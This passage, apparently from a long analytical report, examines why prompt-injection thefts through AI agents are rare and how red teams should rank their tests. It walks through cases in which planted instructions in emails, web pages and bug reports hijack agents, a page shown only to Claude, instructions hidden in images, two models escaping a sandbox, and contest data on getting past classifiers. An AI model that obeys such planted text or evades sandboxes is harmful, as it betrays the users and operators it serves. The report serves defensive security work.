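OpenAI's figures are less reassuring. It published a single robustness score for GPT-5.5, 0.963, down from 0.998 for the previous model, so known attacks succeeded about 18 times as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies an indirect rate of 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol. The two companies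 used different attacks, so their rates don't show whose models are safer.

User confirmation may be the weakest of these protections. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent that kept asking for permission. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89% of such commands. People may take more care over a payment than over one of many technical requests. If they don't, asking for approval reduces q, the chance that an obedient agent leads to a gain, by only about a seventh.

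Classifiers have trouble with attacks that look like normal business. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test of two versions of Prompt Guard, a Meta classifier, on 8,400 emails. The emails came in pairs that were identical except for one clause, which in one email of each pair claimed authority for a request. Given one email of each type, the older version scored the suspicious one higher 43% of the time and the newer version 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

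Results for coding agents are similarly mixed. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models when they used the automatic check. Weeks later, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that made the same product run malicious code about 80% of the time. Willison accepts a reader's objection that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed planted instructions, but the distinction probably wouldn't matter to a victim.

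Thefts were already rare in 2024 and 2025, when defences were weaker and, by Google's account, hijacked systems often couldn't do much. This is the main reason to doubt that defences explain the scarcity. Stronger defences can explain why thefts haven't become common as agents have gained more access, but not why so few happened earlier. If the review of 100 agents is roughly right, many products still lack good defences, and thieves mostly leave those alone too.

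The most plausible reason thieves don't use prompt injection more against mailboxes is that phishing already gives them what they want and, until recently, few assistants could do anything useful for them. On programmers' computers, malicious packages are easier to use. The expected profit is lower still because models seldom obey injected instructions and thieves struggle to turn what they steal into money. Defences have probably become a more important reason during 2026.

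### How much goes unseen?

All three known thefts left records that a theft from a private mailbox might not. Grok's transfer is on a public ledger, Cline's attacker released a package to the public, and Anthropic could examine how the vendor's attacker had used Claude. If an assistant sends a few of a firm's invoices to an attacker, the firm may never find out. If the firm later pays a fraudulent bill, it may blame a stolen password, especially if the assistant has deleted the planted message.

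Attackers can also hide malicious web pages from investigators. Willison describes an attack by the researcher Ayush Paul that got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. The site showed the malicious page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the same address would not have seen it. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

Victims who do notice a theft may not report it. European surveys show that victims of online crime seldom tell the police, according to *Measuring Cybercrime in Europe*, by Aebi, Caneppele and Molnar. A company may have to report a leak of personal data to a regulator, but it may disclose only that someone gained unauthorised access.

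Suppose only one theft in a hundred becomes public, so the three known cases imply 300 thefts. If agents follow 1% of the planted messages they read, and only 5% of messages reach an agent that can act on them, thieves would have needed to send about 600,000 messages. Google and Microsoft filter a large share of the world's email and would probably notice that many similar texts. A thief or spy who wrote a few messages for carefully chosen people could easily escape notice. Hidden thefts are therefore more likely to be targeted than sent in bulk. They are also more likely to involve data than money, because people check their bank balances.

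### Can incident lists and surveys fill the gap?

Public incident databases rely heavily on the press. The OECD's monitor scans news articles for cases, and the AI Incident Database consists largely of news reports that people submit. Both will include a dramatic theft on a social network but miss one that a company settled privately. For thefts from cryptocurrency agents, *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* says there is no public tracker and that sources disagree about the details of some cases. It was written by the makers of a security scanner, who acknowledge their interest.

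Lists can also include cases that were not theft. Brodt and colleagues describe about $47,000 in cryptocurrency as stolen from Freysa, an agent that gave it away in November 2024 on the 482nd attempt. But Freysa was a public game in which players paid for each message and the prize went to whoever persuaded the agent to release the money, so the winner did not steal it. The case does show that a model can be talked into making a payment.

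Florêncio and Herley (2011) explain in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* why surveys of victims can be badly wrong. If researchers survey 1,000 people to represent a population of 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national estimate. In a 2006 US identity theft survey of about 5,000 people, the researchers discarded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion to the total, more than tripling it. Such errors don't cancel out, because reported losses can be huge but can't be negative.

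Rare crimes are even harder to survey, because false reports can outnumber true ones. Suppose one company in 500 has lost money to prompt injection, and one in 100 wrongly says it has, perhaps because it confuses injection with some other fraud. A survey of 1,000 companies would find about two real victims and ten false ones. A larger survey wouldn't help, because both numbers would grow in proportion.

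Florêncio and Herley recommend ignoring any loss estimate that comes without a median, since a mean far above the median shows that a few survey answers dominate the estimate. Cross cites an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average cost of a breach caused by prompt injection. Readers would need to know the median and the number of breaches before relying on that figure. Even a sound average would not show how common such breaches are.

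Security vendors gain customers from alarm, so their warnings deserve some suspicion, but they are more credible when they report finding little. Proofpoint, for example, says the vast majority of reporting on these attacks is research and speculation. Operators, by contrast, have little to gain from announcing that a customer's assistant leaked data, though they like to publish test results that show improvement. Neither group is required to disclose how many real attacks it sees.

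### The ten-year wait for SQL injection

David C warned that prompt injection could follow the path of SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into web forms. The hacker magazine *Phrack* described SQL injection in December 1998. Individual thefts followed, but mass exploitation took about ten years. In 2008 criminals used automated tools to find vulnerable websites and put links to malware on hundreds of thousands of pages. Around the same time, with a market for stolen cards already established, a gang led by Albert Gonzalez used SQL injection in thefts of more than 130 million card numbers, most of them from the payment processor Heartland.

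Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, so it is only four years old. The comparison is imperfect, though, and the differences don't all point the same way:

- An SQL injection that works on a website usually works every time, and the attacker sees the result at once. A planted email may fail for reasons the sender never learns.
- One database could hold millions of card numbers, while a mailbox mostly holds one person's secrets.
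- Each website's owner had to repair their own code, which left old flaws open for years. A developer can replace a model for all its customers in a day.
- Programmers had a complete fix for SQL injection, even if many didn't use it. Prompt injection has none.
- Criminals in 2008 had to write their own tools. Today they can have a model write and test attacks, which could make the wait much shorter.

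Willison predicted that coding agents would have their "Challenger disaster" in 2026, referring to the space shuttle that exploded in 1986. NASA had kept flying shuttles with a known flaw, and each safe flight had made the next seem less risky. By early December, no theft or sabotage by planted text on that scale had become public. One such event would show that the damage can be severe, without explaining why smaller thefts had been so rare.

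### What would separate the explanations?

| Observation | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in email increase after companies adopt logins that phishing can't steal | Deceiving people has paid better |
| Thefts rise in step with the number of agents that can pay, with no change in methods | Too few agents were worth robbing |
| Operators' logs show many attempts, and thefts cluster on the most obedient models | Models obey too rarely |
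| Seized servers hold large amounts of data taken through agents that nobody has managed to sell | Cash-out is the obstacle |
| Thefts jump when someone publishes a way around a safeguard, then fall after the repair | Defences are holding thieves back |
| Investigators of ordinary breaches often find planted text once they look for it | Thefts are common but unseen |

The person who attacked Cline copied a researcher's public test before the developers had fixed the flaw, which is a small piece of evidence for the fifth row. We can't tell from one case how many other thieves are waiting for a method to copy.

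Operators could provide much of the missing evidence by publishing how many real messages contained planted instructions, how often their models followed those instructions, and how often that led to a completed action. Companies that investigate breaches could test the last row by checking agents' logs and mailboxes for planted text. If they found none in 1,000 typical breaches, they could be 95% confident that planted text played a detectable part in fewer than one in 300 such breaches.

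## What should red teams test first?

Operators have to decide what to test without knowing how many thefts go unseen. Many use a red team, meaning people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. A red team can't try everything, so it should start with the cheapest attack that would be profitable against the application, even if the attack is dull. It should also reserve some time for rare attacks that could do unacceptable damage.

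### Research attacks and real ones

Before chatbots became common, researchers studied how to fool classifiers, programs that sort things into categories such as "phishing" and "harmless". They often computed gradients, which show how each small change to an input would alter the model's output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked whether criminals did the same.

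Apruzzese and colleagues found no case of attackers computing gradients in the AI Incident Database, so they turned to a security company that used machine learning to detect phishing pages. In July 2022, its detector was unsure about roughly 9,000 pages. In the small sample they examined closely, attackers had used decades-old tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. The sample would not include any page that fooled the detector completely, because it was drawn only from pages the detector was unsure about. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

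They also looked at 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 about attacks on machine learning, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's labour. Attack papers usually measured effort in queries, the number of inputs an attacker has to try on the model. Query counts can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. The order of submission is only a rough guide to hours worked, but an attacker short of time might well have preferred the method that used more queries.

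### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe what Microsoft's red team learned from more than 80 operations up to October 2024. They advise testers to start with the possible harm and work backwards to how an attacker could cause it. The same model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction. The choice of tests also depends on the model's abilities, since testing a small model with encoded instructions is a waste of time if it can't read encoded text.

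Simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, or better. One model that accepted pictures usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the testers put the instructions in an image. The testers also found a flaw that a red team testing only the model would have missed. A video application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a standard video program, and a malicious file could have given an attacker access to internal systems.

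Bullwinkel and colleagues chose these cases from their own work and don't report how often each method succeeded. The cases are good evidence that simple attacks can work on real products, but they don't show what share of weaknesses a simple test would find.

### What contests measure

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a contest to manipulate a simulated mail assistant. Contestants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. They could not see the assistant's answers, and a simulated user asked it only for a summary or for information on some topic. At the hardest level, the message also had to include a profit forecast from someone else's email.

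Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts using 208,095 different prompts. The table shows how far the attempts got in the first phase, which was the larger of the two.

| Stage | Attempts remaining |
|---|---|
| Contestant submits the email | 371,000 |
| Assistant retrieves it | 362,000 |
| Defences fail to detect it | 180,000 |
| Model calls the mail tool | 7,200 |
| Address is correct | 6,100 |
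| Content is correct | 3,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the attempts succeeded. Only 4% of the emails that the defences missed got the model to call the mail tool, compared with about 19% of those they caught. Text that gets the model to follow an attacker's instructions therefore seems to be easier to detect. Multiplying the rate at which a model follows such instructions by the rate at which a filter misses them, with each measured separately, would give almost three times the real rate of undetected tool calls.

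The contestants had advantages a thief would lack. They knew which defences they faced, learned which stage each email had reached, and suffered no penalty for failing.

Other contests have tested a wider range of agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 scenarios. Gray Swan ran that contest and the one Dziemian and colleagues analysed, and now holds such contests regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection AI, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

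A larger contest in October 2026 offered $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Its targets included production agents, meaning models inside the software that customers use. The best contestant on Gray Swan's original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, says attacking agents takes much more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to take part. If he is right, the best-defended agents have also become harder for thieves to attack.

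These contests give good estimates of how often a skilled person can mislead a model. But the organisers choose the harmful action and pay for it, so contestants never have to find a victim or sell what they steal. Contestants may therefore often succeed at an attack that no thief would bother with.

### A procedure for choosing tests

The following procedure combines Microsoft's advice with the profit formula:

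1. List what the application can read, who can write to the things it reads, and what it can do without a person's approval.
2. Match attacker profiles to that list.
3. Estimate how often each attack would succeed in a year, and multiply by the loss each time.
4. Starting with the largest expected losses, test the cheapest version of each attack that would pay.
5. Add a defence, repeat the test, and measure how much more the attacker has to spend or how much less the attacker gains.

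The list in the first step should include everything the tools allow, even actions the model normally refuses. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends designing on the assumption that the model could take any of these actions, and Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise advise assuming that a model given untrusted text could produce any output.

For the second step, red teams can start from a table by Hashemi Natanzi and Tang that pairs types of access with typical attacks and defences. If an attacker controls a web page or an email, for example, the defences include labelling where text came from and giving the agent fewer powers. The red team has to add the attacker's motive and budget. According to Gavish, human testers at Google work from realistic user profiles.

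Red teams can reuse the wording of attacks across applications. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes 1,433 winning attacks from a contest run with the University of California, Berkeley. For example, a fake executive approval that worked on an expenses agent was essentially the same trick as one that inflated an order on a supply agent. But a trick that works on both may gain an attacker far more from one than the other, so each operator needs its own ranking of what to test first.

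### A support chatbot that can give refunds

Suppose a shop's chatbot handles 200,000 conversations a year, can see order histories and can pay refunds without human approval. Customers try to get an undeserved refund in 1% of conversations and succeed in 15% of those attempts. The 15% success rate is close to the one in Jingyu Zhang's tests of shop chatbots, but the other figures in this example are assumptions that a real shop would replace with figures from its own records.

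| Attack | Successes per year | Loss each time | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer talks the chatbot into a refund | 300 | $60 | $18,000 |
| A method that works spreads online and brings 2,500 false refunds | 0.1 | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| The chatbot reveals other customers' details | 0.01 | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Someone publishes an absurd promise | 20 | $100 | $2,000 |
| Someone runs up the model bill | 1 | $1,200 | $1,200 |

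The first tests should therefore be requests that an ordinary customer could write in ten minutes. Some should be plain lies with no prompt injection, such as a claim that a parcel never arrived. The testers should tell the same lies to the shop's human staff. If the staff also give in 15% of the time, the problem is the shop's refund policy rather than its chatbot.

Next, the testers should check whether the same wording works repeatedly from different accounts, because the second row of the table depends on this. Attacks that take an expert days to prepare can wait, since one refund brings in only $60 and repeating the attack would take many accounts.

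The shop could let the chatbot approve refunds only up to $20 and send larger ones to staff. If the staff catch the false claims and the cheats settle for $20, the total for the first two rows would fall from $33,000 to $11,000 a year. Checking 5,000 honest refunds at $3 each would cost $15,000, so the limit would save $7,000 overall. If the shop looked only at individual customers, the limit would seem to cost more than it saved.

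### A coding agent

Now suppose a software company gives its programmers an agent that reads bug reports, installs packages and runs commands on their computers. These figures are also assumptions, except for the $25,000 loss, which matches the bill one software architect received after someone stole a key.

| Attack | Successes per year | Loss each time | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
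| A malicious package or add-on steals credentials | 0.2 | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| A thief uses the company's model key | 0.5 | $25,000 | $12,500 |
| Planted text gets the agent to reveal a credential | 0.04 | $300,000 | $12,000 |
| A vandal's instruction deletes files | 0.1 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The largest expected loss doesn't depend on whether the model follows planted instructions, so the red team could start by running a harmless program in each environment where the agent runs, to see which passwords and keys it can read. The team could then check whether the model's API key has a spending limit. It would plant instructions in bug reports, as the thief did in the Cline case, only after those checks.

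The chatbot needs different tests from the coding agent mainly because its attacker is the user. The model's judgement is one of the few things stopping that user from getting the money, so most of the tests are conversations. The coding agent's user is the victim, and most of its tests check what a hostile program or instruction could reach.

The shop can also check its estimates within weeks by reviewing a sample of refunds. The software company can't, because at 0.2 thefts a year it has an 82% chance of going a year without a malicious package stealing credentials, so it would learn very little about its defences from a year without a theft.

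### Measuring a defence by what it costs the attacker

A success rate counts every attempt equally, regardless of what the attacker spent or gained. Red teams can also measure the hours of work behind each success, the attacker's total spending (including the value of that time) divided by the number of successes, and the victim's loss from each success.

Two possible defences for the shop's chatbot are training the model to resist manipulation and limiting automatic refunds to $20. As in the profit estimates, an attempt takes ten minutes and costs the customer $4 in time and risk.

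| Measure | No defence | Training | $20 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Attacker time per success | 67 minutes | 200 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Money per success | $27 | $80 | $27 |
| Shop's loss per success | $60 | $60 | $20 |
| Attacker's profit per success | +$33 | −$20 | −$7 |

Both defences make the attack unprofitable, but a red team that reported only success rates would conclude that the limit had no effect. The result also depends on how much attackers value their time. Someone who puts no value on the ten minutes and counts only the $1 risk of losing the account would still profit under either defence, although the limit would reduce the shop's loss.

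For the coding agent, the profit estimates for credential theft imply that a planted instruction that could yield a $5,000 publishing token is profitable if agents obey it more than 0.22% of the time. Training that cut obedience from 2.5% to 0.25% would leave the attack barely profitable. If the company moved the token out of the agent's reach and left only keys worth $20, agents would have to obey 55% of the time for the attacker to break even, with no change to the model.

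Red teams can also use contest results to estimate how long a successful attack takes. Contestants needed an average of about 200 attempts per success against Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt takes two minutes, a success takes an average of nearly seven hours against Claude Opus 4.5 and 24 minutes against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Abdelnabi and colleagues counted how many attempts teams made before they first got past each defence. The average was 89 for a text classifier and 506 for a language model that judged each email. These averages leave out teams that never succeeded, and a few very persistent teams pull them up. The difference matters most when people make the attempts by hand. At two minutes an attempt, getting past the classifier would take about three hours and getting past the language model about 17. Automated attempts at one cent each would cost $0.89 for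 the classifier and $5.06 for the language model.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of harmful request. But even a well-protected model may take only a day's work to jailbreak. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

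The hours spent developing an attack are part of the fixed cost F in the profit formula. Reuse spreads that cost, so a red team should also report how widely an attacker could reuse a successful attack. At $100 an hour, six hours of work costs $600, or $0.60 per user if 1,000 people share the result. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 63 nearly identical attacks together worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

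Prize money is a poor guide to an attacker's costs. That contest offered $40,000 and produced 8,648 successes, or less than $5 each. Gray Swan puts the prize pool for an earlier contest at $171,800, and Zou counts 60,000 successful attacks in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, or about $2.86 each. But only 161 of the thousands of contestants in the earlier contest won any cash, so most of the labour was free, and an attacker who had to pay for it would spend far more.

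Bug bounties give a better idea of what a serious break is worth. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI now offers nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (Firerun, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the cloud company Vercel offered $1,000 to $50,000 per flaw in its sandbox, an isolated environment where agents run code. A thief who found a $50,000 flaw would be foolish to use it to steal one $5,000 token, but might use it if it gave access to 20 companies. The cost of finding such flaws may fall quickly. In July, according to Firerun, two OpenAI models escaped from a different sandbox by combining eight or nine previously unknown flaws.

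Defences can also make a model less accurate. Raff, Benaroch and Farris compare an ordinary classifier with one hardened against attacks in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They assume that attacks always fool the ordinary classifier, and that the hardened one misclassifies attacks only as often as normal inputs. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than A × p, where A is the ordinary classifier's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the limit is 0.95 percentage points, before counting the cost of training. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 8.7 points.

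### Attackers will change their methods

A serious objection to testing low-effort attacks first is that attackers adapt. A defence that stops today's low-effort attacks may only push attackers to ones that take slightly more effort. A red team that keeps using the old attacks will record a success rate near zero and conclude that the application is safe.

Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed their contestants' attacks on models that had done well on standard tests, which mostly use fixed templates. Fewer than 5% of attacks in earlier tests had succeeded against SecAlign, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection, but 32% of the contestants' attacks did. For GPT-5, the success rate rose from at most 0.2% on earlier agent tests to about 23%. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the increase, but the contestants' emails were also much more varied than the templates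 and often read like normal office mail.

Collecting more attacks doesn't necessarily help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained copies of a small model on attacks from two automated tools. One tool had found 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. New attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller one. The researchers think the first tool had mostly reworded a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small test, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of four such comparisons.

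The researchers then rewarded a tool for finding new techniques and trained models on the results. Ready-made attacks succeeded against these models less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the difficult tasks.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls for security tests that keep evolving. It also reports that attacks that beat the strongest models often work on weaker ones, but rarely the other way round. A red team that practises only on weaker models may therefore learn little about stronger ones.

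A defence raises an attacker's costs only to those of the next cheapest method. Suppose training cuts the success rate of known refund tricks from 15% to 5%, raising the cost per success from $27 to $80. If a customer can find a new wording that works 12% of the time, each success costs only $33, plus the time spent finding the wording. The training then adds little more than $6 to the customer's cost per success, rather than $53. The $20 limit is harder to get around because no wording can change it.

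### Splitting the budget

The objection is a good reason to test more than simple attacks, but simple attacks still need testing. Many attackers copy old methods, and Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. An operator that prepared only for experts could lose money every day to people who simply ask for a refund. Red teams can divide their time between the two. The following split of 100 days is a judgement, not a result of any study.

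| Type of test | Refund chatbot | Coding agent | How to judge the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap attacks that pay now | 60 days | 40 days | Attacker's profit per success |
| Attempts to get around each defence by testers who know how it works | 30 days | 30 days | Hours and money needed for the next success |
| Rare, severe harm | 10 days | 30 days | Worst outcome that testers can reach |

Testers should keep trying to get around a defence after it blocks the original attack, and each success should lead to a repair and another round of testing. Microsoft repeated this cycle with its Phi-3 models. Combined defences are also harder to get past. In the second phase of the mail contest, no one got past all the defences together when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini.

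Rare, severe harm needs its own share of testing because its rank by expected loss depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well. Suppose a spy could use the coding agent to hide a flaw in software that the company ships to its customers, costing the company $50 million. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the expected loss is $50,000, which would put it second in the table. At 0.01% it would be $5,000, near the bottom, and at 1% it would be $500,000, far above everything else.

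With a separate share, the company doesn't have to settle on a number before testing. Testers can assume that the spy controls everything the agent writes and check whether anything else would stop the change from reaching customers. One undetected route is enough to fail the test, even if it took weeks to find.

The same rule applies to developers testing whether their models could help someone cause mass deaths. The Star describes how AISI's testers used a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to an AI system until it gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture. That much effort is reasonable when a single success could kill many people, though it would make no sense for a $60 refund. The operator of a refund chatbot can leave most of this testing to the model's developer.

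Worst-case testing can use up any budget, because testers can always imagine something worse. The list from the first step of the procedure limits testing to harms the application could cause, so testers needn't check whether a chatbot leaks medical records it can't see. The list needs updating whenever the application gains a new capability. If the shop later let its chatbot change delivery addresses, a thief could redirect someone else's laptop, and a successful manipulation might be worth $1,000 instead of $60.
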